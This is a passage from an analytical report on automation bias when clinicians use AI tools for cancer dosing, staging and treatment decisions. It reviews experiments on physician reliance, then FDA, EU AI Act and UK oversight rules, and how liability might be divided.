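Higher doses control more tumours and damage more healthy tissue, so the third row implies that most changes raised the dose in lung cancer and lowered it in liver cancer. The clinicians generally adjusted their doses towards the software's recommendation, and made larger adjustments when their initial dose was further from it.

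The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, where 0 means clinicians' doses for the same patient are no more alike than doses for different patients, and 1 means all the clinicians chose the same dose for each patient. Agreement rose in both cancers but remained low, and with so few patients, the margins of error before and after overlap widely.

The averages don't show how much individual clinicians differed. Two of the nine changed none of their lung doses, while at least one changed all of them. One of the two wrote that "it's hard to have any confidence in these recommendations" because several trials had found no benefit from raising the dose. The same clinician was more receptive to the recommendations for liver cancer, and cut one patient's dose from 7 to 4 Gy after the software recommended 4.2 Gy.

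The other clinician who changed nothing gave the software the highest trust rating for all eight patients. Niraula and colleagues count this person among those who did not believe in the system, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings. The clinician may already have chosen similar doses, or may have trusted the software without wanting to depart from normal practice. Across all the clinicians, trust ratings tended to be higher when the chosen dose was closer to the software's (a correlation of 0.59 in lung cancer and 0.70 in liver cancer, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking). This does not show that trust caused clinicians to follow the advice, because they can rate advice as trustworthy when it matches what they already thought.

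### Why more agreement does not mean better doses

Suppose three clinicians choose 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 Gy for the same patient, and the software recommends 3.0. If each moves halfway towards the recommendation, their doses become 2.5, 2.7 and 3.0, and the gap between the highest and lowest halves. The group has improved if 3.0 was the best dose, but if the best dose was 2.0, their average error has grown from about 0.5 to 0.7 Gy. Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases.

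Niraula and colleagues had no independent way to tell which of these had happened. They knew how each patient had fared on the dose actually given, but not how the patient would have fared on the other doses. So they scored the changed decisions with the software's own estimates:

**score = chance of tumour control × (1 − chance of complications)**

A perfect result would score 1. Among the changed decisions, the average score rose by only 0.001 in lung cancer and 0.006 in liver cancer, which the article describes as an overall improvement. In lung cancer, the median change was slightly negative, so more than half of the changed doses scored worse than the ones they replaced. The measure is also circular, because a clinician who moved towards a bad recommendation could score higher if the same bad estimates produced both the recommendation and the score.

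The software's estimates were weakest for liver cancer, where the data were most lopsided. Of the 99 liver patients whose records were used to train it, 95 had their tumour controlled, so it predicted a high chance of control for everyone at almost any dose. This makes a lower dose look attractive, because it reduces complications with seemingly no loss of tumour control. That could help explain why three quarters of the dose changes in liver cancer were reductions.

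No clinicians reviewed their decisions a second time without the software, so some of the 75 changes might have happened without its advice. The developers had also trained the software on these patients' data, so its advice was probably better than it would be at a new hospital.

The article reports no evidence of overreliance. This is weak reassurance, since the researchers did not include deliberately wrong advice to see whether clinicians would reject it. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) partly funded the work, and its article *Will Experts Use Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Making Cancer Treatment Decisions?* goes further, crediting some clinicians with rejecting potentially harmful suggestions. They did reject suggestions they thought were harmful, but without a known correct dose, nobody can say how often they were right.

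### A trial's result against a model's prediction

Clinicians choosing a treatment usually have evidence besides the software's output, especially from randomised trials. A trial gives the average result for its participants, who may be younger or healthier than the patient in the clinic. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tested what physicians do when a model's prediction for one patient contradicts a trial's result.

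Researchers recruited 32 physicians and gave each 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a cancer of antibody-producing cells in the bone marrow. Every patient was a newly diagnosed 62-year-old man. The cases differed in the patient's general fitness and in whether he had kidney disease, chronic lung disease, or high-risk genetic changes in the cancer. The physicians chose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue".

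The physicians received information in stages and had to choose at each one. They first saw the results of a simulated trial, in which red always kept the cancer from worsening for longer and side effects were similar. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for this patient. After choosing again, they learned whether the model's training data had included similar patients and how well the model had performed in external validation (on data from elsewhere).

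When the model's prediction agreed with the trial and both applied to the patient, all 32 physicians chose red before and after seeing it. The table shows how many switched when the prediction was less favourable to red. In all these cases, the model had been trained on similar patients, though the physicians did not yet know this.

| Model's prediction for red | Switched, patient eligible for the trial | Switched, patient too unwell for the trial |
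|---|---|---|
| Longer control of the cancer, but more side effects | 9 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| No longer control, similar side effects | 21 of 32 | 18 of 32 |
| No longer control, and more side effects | 28 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

The top left cell is the least surprising, because a modest change in side effects seldom outweighs a survival benefit. The middle row is more striking, because two thirds of the physicians followed a model they had been told almost nothing about and abandoned the treatment that the trial supported, even though the trial fitted the patient well.

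Hussain and colleagues regard this as consistent with automation bias. The argument for this is that randomised trials are normally the strongest evidence on treatment, and a careful reader would want to know how a model had performed before trusting it over a trial.

The experiment shows that an unvalidated prediction can strongly influence physicians' treatment choices, but not that it led them to the wrong treatment. The physicians had to choose before the next stage showed them the validation results, and they could not defer or ask a colleague. The screen labelled the trial "Population Level" and the prediction "Patient Level", which made the prediction look more relevant. In both eligible cases where the model predicted that control would not last longer, the patient had high-risk genetic changes, a sensible reason to doubt that the trial's average applied. The physicians' confidence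 also fell when the prediction contradicted the trial, so they had noticed the conflict. And because the data were invented, neither treatment was actually better.

The participants also differed from the specialists on a tumour board. Half were residents in internal medicine, and only three were fully trained specialists. The researchers had invited 284 physicians, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in AI.

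### What validation data, uncertainty and explanations changed

Information about the model's validation affected the physicians' confidence more than their choices. The clearest example is the case of a patient with kidney disease who was too unwell for the trial. The model predicted that the red treatment would not control his cancer for longer than the blue one, and 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. They then learned that the model had not been trained on patients like him. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again.

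In a similar case, the model also predicted more side effects with blue. This time nine physicians changed their choice after learning about the training data, and half of the group ended up choosing red. A warning about the model may influence physicians more when they already have a reason to hesitate, though two cases are too few to be sure.

Interviews with six of the physicians suggest why a warning can fail to make physicians more cautious. The model's validation results were good, but its training data had included no similar patients. One physician treated this gap in the data as "a disclaimer and not a big deal", and another felt more confident because the warning seemed honest. A model can perform well on average and still fail for an unusual patient, so showing a reassuring overall figure beside the warning encourages physicians to discount the warning. Unlike most of the survey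 group, interviewees tended to return to the treatment that the trial supported, possibly because a researcher was listening to them reason aloud.

In three of the cases, physicians also saw the result of a replication test, which checks whether the model can reproduce the trial's findings on a matched group of patients from medical records. Their confidence appropriately rose after a successful test and fell after a failed one, though the change was statistically significant in only one case. But 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe what the test involved. They responded to the words "successful" and "failed", and would presumably have responded the same way if a developer had used those words for a much weaker test.

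There is less evidence on how clinicians respond to displays of uncertainty. ARCliDS showed the average recommendation of five models with a margin of error, but every clinician saw this together with the recommended dose and the outcome estimates, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of displaying uncertainty. In written comments, some clinicians said the margins seemed suspiciously small and doubted a curve in which a large change in dose barely changed the risk of complications.

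The clinicians had good reason to check the recommended dose again. The margin displayed with it reflected how far the five models differed from one another. Models that learn from the same few patients can share a mistake and agree closely on a wrong dose. Clinicians who take a narrow margin to mean the dose is probably right will rely on it too much. It would help if the display also showed a warning that the training data contained few patients like the one being treated.

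Outcome estimates probably influenced the doses more. Clinicians who left comments mentioned them often, and some used the curves to find a dose with fewer complications than the recommended one. This differs from the usual picture of a reviewer who accepts or rejects advice. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that decision support should more often work this way, giving clinicians separate pieces of information to reason with. One of their sepsis prototypes estimates the risk that a patient will need a second-line drug under whichever plan the doctor selects. A tumour board could use something similar to compare surgery first with drug treatment first. But a clinician who reasons carefully from a wrong estimate, such as the flat tumour control curve in liver cancer, will still reach a poor decision.

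According to Sivaraman and colleagues, explanations of individual recommendations have inconsistent effects on reliance and performance across studies. Hussain and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Such explanations raise trust without making reliance more appropriate. Hussain and colleagues also cite work by Adam and colleagues in which telling people what to do biased their decisions more than describing the situation did. For this reason, the myeloma tool showed only predicted outcomes and no recommended treatment. Most physicians still followed the predictions when these removed the red option's advantage.

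### When the outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested whether physicians who follow poor advice notice when patients do badly. The participants treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and half as having low sensitivity. Physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

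The patients' labels were unrelated to their recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
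|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug (105 physicians)** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Useless drug (118 physicians)** | | | |
| Patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the effective drug, the physicians rated its effect in the low-sensitivity group almost exactly right but overrated it in the other group. Their treatment decisions did more damage, because each physician left an average of about 13 of the 30 low-sensitivity patients untreated, and the drug would have cured six or seven of those untreated.

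How the physicians used the drug helps explain why they did not learn. A physician who treats 27 of 30 patients in one group sees about 19 treated patients recover, but has only three untreated patients for comparison. In the other group, the same physician treats about 17 and sees about 12 recover. The recovery rate is the same, but the physician has more successes to remember from the group the AI favoured. Most patients given the useless drug got better anyway, so each recovery looked like a success for the treatment.

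Neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. Those who called the labels unreliable were apparently influenced about as much as the others, so asking clinicians how much they trust a tool may reveal little about how they will use it.

The task was far simpler than any decision in oncology. The physicians made a yes-or-no choice about one drug, with no medical history, test result or colleague to consult. They did not know enough about the disease to question the label, and nobody told them whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been reasonable given this uncertainty, although that does not excuse the final ratings, which should have reflected the recoveries. The researchers also had no comparison group that received labels from a human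 expert. In their earlier experiments, members of the public made the same mistakes with labels that did not come from an AI, so the problem may be a general weakness in learning from misleading categories.

Some of the simplifications made learning easier than it would be in a hospital. Feedback was immediate, each outcome was clear, and the 60 patients differed only in their label. An oncologist may wait years for each outcome and sees patients who differ in many ways. If software labels a group of patients as unlikely to benefit from chemotherapy and doctors stop offering it to them, the hospital's records will soon contain too few treated patients to show that the label was wrong. Correcting the error would take a trial or a deliberate comparison with hospitals that still offer the treatment.

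### Fewer errors at tumour boards

Tests with whole tumour boards would be more relevant than any of these experiments, because specialists would discuss the advice together. The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) has announced two such studies. ESMO's *Artificial intelligence can assist multidisciplinary tumour boards make faster and data-informed decisions* reports "fewer errors and higher agreement between professionals" when AI supported the decisions. A limited search did not find the studies themselves, so their designs, how they defined errors and who judged those errors are unconfirmed. The announcement alone is not good evidence that the boards made better decisions.

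Whether software appears to reduce errors could depend on how an error is defined. Suppose a tumor board departs from the guideline for 20 of 100 patients. In ten of these cases it has a good reason, such as a patient too frail for the standard drugs, and in the other ten it has made a mistake. The board then starts using software that retrieves the guideline, and follows the guideline for everyone. If any departure from the guideline counts as an error, errors fall from 20 to none. But the ten patients who needed a different plan now have unsuitable ones, so the number of bad plans is still ten.

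Reviewers who know which plans had AI support may also rate those plans more kindly or more harshly, and reviewers who saw the AI's recommendation may share its mistakes. Higher agreement between professionals could result from their all having read the same advice, as in the example of the three radiotherapy doses.

The magazine Cancerworld describes an evaluation outside oncology that compared clinicians who used software from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, with clinicians who did not. It covered 39,849 visits. The software showed a green, yellow or red signal at certain decision points and left the choice to the clinician. Clinicians who used it made 13% fewer treatment errors. This is a relative reduction, so its practical importance depends on how common and how serious the errors were. Fewer errors also may not lead to better health. The randomised trial in Kenyan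 primary care described earlier found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days.

Researchers could adapt the deliberate-error test suggested earlier for staging to cancer treatment recommendations. They could plant mistakes that no specialist would defend, such as surgery alone for a patient whose biopsy shows N2a disease, or bevacizumab for someone with severe bleeding. This would avoid much of the dispute over the best plan. Each board would first record its own choice. Some boards would then see the draft plan and decide again, while others would reconsider their choice without a draft.

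## Legal duties and responsibility for the decision

Suppose a staging tool returns N0 for the patient with the 2.5 cm lung tumour, a clinician accepts it, and the patient has surgery without the drugs that should have come first. Product rules set out what the tool's maker had to do before selling it, and in the EU they will eventually give the hospital duties as well. Whether anyone must compensate the patient, and who, depends on liability rules. Most of the recent law on medical AI is product rules, which depend heavily on a clinician being able to check the output.

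### When software counts as a device in the US

Makers of many medical devices need the FDA's permission before they can sell them. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency last revised on 29 January, explains how it applies the exclusion. Software has to meet all four of these conditions:

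- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a radiology report or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It enables that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software.

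The guidance is not binding, but it shows where the FDA plans to enforce the law. A tool that gives patients a treatment recommendation based on records they upload would be a device. Hao and colleagues had this use in mind.

The condition on images covers CT, MRI and pathology slides, so software that measures a lung nodule or marks a suspicious region is a device even if a radiologist reviews every mark. The FDA offers little justification beyond the wording of the law and its long history of regulating such products. However, its account of medical information, which broadly covers what clinicians might tell each other when discussing a patient, suggests a reason. A colleague can question a radiologist's statement that a node is enlarged, but the pixels of a scan have no meaning until a person or software interprets them.

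The FDA treats genetic data in much the same way. If a doctor enters an EGFR result from an authorised test and the software lists the approved lung cancer drugs, the software can fall outside the definition of a device. But software that recommends drugs based on a file of the patient's gene variants is a device.

Text-based software can be a device too. In one FDA example, software uses a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, to suggest follow-up options. It remains a device because the doctor can't see exactly what information it used, whether the training data resemble the doctor's own patients, or which factors most influenced the suggestions.

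The FDA has become more lenient towards software that gives a single recommendation. According to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), the agency's 2022 guidance excluded software from the device rules only if it listed several options. Critics objected that developers had to invent alternatives even when guidelines clearly favoured one treatment. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions for exclusion.

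The FDA's closest example to a cancer staging tool is software that takes a radiologist's findings, drafts a summary for the report, and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation for a clinician to review, revise and finalise. The FDA would not enforce the device rules against it unless the software also analysed the image or relied on sources that the medical community does not accept.

### What independent review means

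To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and validated the software. For each patient, the output should include the relevant facts and point out missing or unexpected data. A doctor should be able to see how the patient's details led to the recommendation.

The FDA also says that automation bias gets worse when a decision is urgent. Software for time-critical decisions can't meet the review condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to check its reasoning.

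Choosing a cancer treatment is rarely urgent in this sense, since a tumour board can usually wait a few days for a scan or biopsy result. But the board may have only two or three minutes to discuss the patient. The FDA's test concerns what the maker intends, and in several examples the FDA assumes that the clinician will have "sufficient time and training". A tool could therefore pass the test even if nobody at the meeting opens the report.

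### The EU's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices. Current device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in at least class IIa, according to AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi*, and that class requires a notified body. Most staging and treatment tools will therefore probably be high-risk.

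Article 14 of the Act sets out the requirements for human oversight. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while using it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
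- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

The Act names automation bias, but it requires makers only to enable people to stay aware of it. A maker might argue that a warning on the screen meets this requirement, although awareness alone is unlikely to prevent many errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on makers and does not deal adequately with the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Makers can redesign the screen, but they can't reduce the number of cases a tumour board has to review.

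Article 14 allows makers to specify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out. The maker of a staging tool could, for example, require the radiologist to record an N category before the software shows its own. The Act itself does not require this. It requires at least two people to verify a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, but it does not require the same for a cancer stage.

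Under the Act, the hospital is a deployer, an organisation that uses a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers. The hospital must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time to open the scan, though the article does not mention time. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If the tool reads radiology reports, the hospital would have good reason to check whether its radiologists describe the lymph nodes in every report.

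If the hospital has reason to think that normal use of the system poses a risk, it must tell the maker and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, which must be at least six months. Six months is too short for staging, since a missed node may go unnoticed for a year or more.

Article 26 also gives people the right to know when high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some used in employment, help to make decisions about them. This right would not normally cover a staging tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, although consent and data protection laws may still require doctors to inform the patient.

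### Which EU rules apply in late 2026

These AI Act duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the new date for medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The date for the systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same two dates for hospitals' duties. In the meantime, a staging tool still has to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR).

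Industry groups wanted AI requirements for medical devices to apply only through device law, so that manufacturers would not have to comply with two sets of rules. The European Parliament supported a version of this, but the final Omnibus left medical devices under both device law and the AI Act.

The question is open again because the EU is revising the MDR. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove duplicate AI requirements and have the European Commission propose rules adapted to medical devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The committee's negotiating position has not changed the law. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned against taking medical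 devices out of the AI Act in its September 2026 press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*. Its members have a commercial interest because they test and certify products.

According to AboutPharma, the European Commission's proposed revision would put software for non-serious conditions in class I, where the maker declares that the product complies and needs no certificate from a notified body. Software for serious or critical situations would stay in a higher class, so most cancer staging tools would probably still need independent assessment.

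### The UK

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Great Britain, software whose intended purpose makes it a medical device must comply with the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces. In July 2026 the MHRA published guidance on software that records and summarises consultations, and more findings from AI Airlock, its programme for working out how to regulate medical AI. Arnold & Porter's account of those findings identifies some difficulties that a staging tool would also raise, such as deciding whether a product is a device and regulating it as it changes. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that both agencies are still working on rules better suited to generative AI, which includes large language models.

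### Two tools under these rules

The table gives the likely legal positions of a tool that works out a lung cancer patient's stage from a radiology report and a tool like AI-Path that predicts a breast cancer patient's risk of recurrence from a tissue slide. These positions would depend on the exact product and the maker's claims for it.

| | Stage from a report | Risk from a slide |
|---|---|---|
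| US | May avoid the device rules if a clinician can review the basis | Device, because it analyses a medical image |
| EU | Probably a high-risk medical device | Probably a high-risk medical device |
| What the reviewer can check | The report's wording, the TNM rules and the edition | The patient's identity, the slide's quality and whether the tool suits this patient |
| What the reviewer can't check from these | Whether the report leaves out something visible on the scan | How the image led to the score |

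A reviewer can check the staging tool's reasoning if the tool quotes the report's sentence about the enlarged mediastinal node and cites the ninth-edition rule for N2a. The reviewer can't discover a node this way if the report omits it, but the tool would at least show the gap if it displayed missing information, as the FDA advises.

The maker might also struggle to show that only one answer is clinically appropriate. The report of "possible invasion" described by Yeh and colleagues could support stage IIA or stage IV, depending on how the reader interprets that phrase. A tool that returns one stage for such a report hides that choice from the clinician, so it has a weaker case for the FDA's leniency.

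Many products that use a large language model rely on another company's model, and little is known about its training data, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). This makes it hard for a product's maker to give clinicians the description that the FDA recommends. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, which is neither draft nor final guidance, suggests testing such devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first on knowledge and safety and then under realistic clinical conditions.

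US law relies less on clinicians to examine the slide tool's reasoning because the FDA can require evidence from its maker. That evidence can show how well the score ranks patients on average, but not whether it is right for a particular patient. The EU rules also allow a pathologist to override the score, but nothing on the slide shows when to do so.

In the EU, it seems hard to argue that a tool that reads reports to stage cancer is not a medical device, because doctors use the stage to choose treatment. A maker might still claim that the tool is exempt because it only drafts text for a doctor to approve. Legal 500 describes a similar dispute over software that drafts consultation notes, with opinion moving towards treating it as a device.

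### Professional guidance and oncologists' views

ESMO's 2025 guidance on large language models (ELCAP) divides them into tools for patients, tools for health professionals, and background systems that work within hospital records. For professionals' tools, it calls for formal validation, openness about limitations, and explicit human accountability for clinical decisions. Background systems need testing before use, continuous monitoring, and revalidation when the hospital changes its processes or data. A tool that adds a stage to the patient's record without notifying anyone could count as a professional tool or a background system, so the hospital would be wise to follow the advice for both. ELCAP is professional advice, not law, and it leaves more autonomous AI agents to future guidance.

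*Perspectives of Oncologists on the Ethical Implications of Using Artificial Intelligence for Cancer Care* (Hantel, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 204 US oncologists about who should be responsible for medico-legal problems caused by AI. Respondents could choose more than one answer; 90.7% chose AI developers, 47.1% physicians and 43.1% hospitals. Oncologists have an obvious interest in sharing the liability, and their opinions do not determine what a court would decide.

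The survey also asked respondents what they would do if an AI recommended a different treatment from the one they had planned. The most common answer, from 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. This is reasonable when both treatments are acceptable and differ in their side effects, but it is a poor response when the plans differ because the tool recorded N0 and the oncologist recorded N2a. The patient can't determine which nodal stage is correct, so someone needs to look at the scan again or sample the node.

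Most of the oncologists (76.5%) agreed that they should protect patients from biased AI tools, but only 27.9% were confident that they could recognise a model whose data poorly represented their patients.

### Who pays compensation

Neither the FDA's guidance nor Article 14 sets out who must compensate an injured patient. In the US and the UK, a patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the care fell below an accepted professional standard and caused harm. Following or rejecting a tool's advice does not by itself settle whether the doctor was negligent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It allows a patient to claim against a maker by proving a defect, damage and a causal link, even if the maker was not careless.

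Proving that a staging error caused harm can be difficult, even when nobody disputes the error. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligence delayed a man's treatment for lymphoma and reduced his estimated chance of surviving ten years without disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance by three votes to two. A cancer patient who misses a treatment that improves survival by a few percentage points could face the same obstacle, whether a person or a tool caused the mistake.

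### The case for holding the clinician responsible

There are good reasons to hold the clinician responsible. The clinician can examine the patient, order another test and refuse the recommendation, while the system's maker probably knows nothing about the patient. Clinicians who know they will have to answer for a decision also have a reason to check it. And patients need someone who can explain why they are having surgery before other treatment. If the PET-CT report in the file describes a bright mediastinal node and the reviewer signs off N0 without reading the report, the reviewer deserves much of the blame.

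The main objection to holding the clinician responsible is that their control may be only nominal. We normally blame people for a mistake only if they could have avoided it and could reasonably have known that something was wrong. A surgeon with two minutes, no access to the scan and an N0 result that looks certain may have been unable to do either. The researcher Johannes Walter makes a similar point in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

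Defenders of clinician responsibility can reply that nobody has to rely on a tool they can't check. That is fair to a consultant who chose the tool and could have ignored it, but much less fair to a junior doctor whose hospital bought the software, built it into the meeting and lengthened the patient list to match.

### The case for sharing responsibility

A better approach is to divide responsibility by who could most easily have prevented the error. For the patient with the missed node, this would depend on how the mistake happened.

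| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The radiologist left the node out of the report | The radiologist |
| The report described the node, but the tool returned N0 | The maker, with the reviewer as a second check |
| The tool used the eighth edition of TNM | The maker, and the hospital if it knew and kept using the tool |
| The reviewer had no access to the scan or no time to open it | The hospital |
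| The reviewer saw conflicting evidence and signed anyway | The reviewer |

When responsibility is shared, there is a risk that each party may blame another. The system's maker can point to the clinician's signature, the clinician to the hospital's workload, and the hospital to the maker's instructions. The patient then faces three opponents who all have better access to the evidence than the patient does.

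Hospitals can reduce this risk by agreeing on duties before they use a tool. The contract can require the maker to update the staging rules by a fixed date. The hospital can name the person who confirms the N category and reserve time for them to do it. Besides the audit records described earlier, the hospital needs to keep the software version, the reviewer's own first answer and a record of which scans and reports the reviewer opened. Without those records, it may be impossible to tell two years later which row of the table applies.
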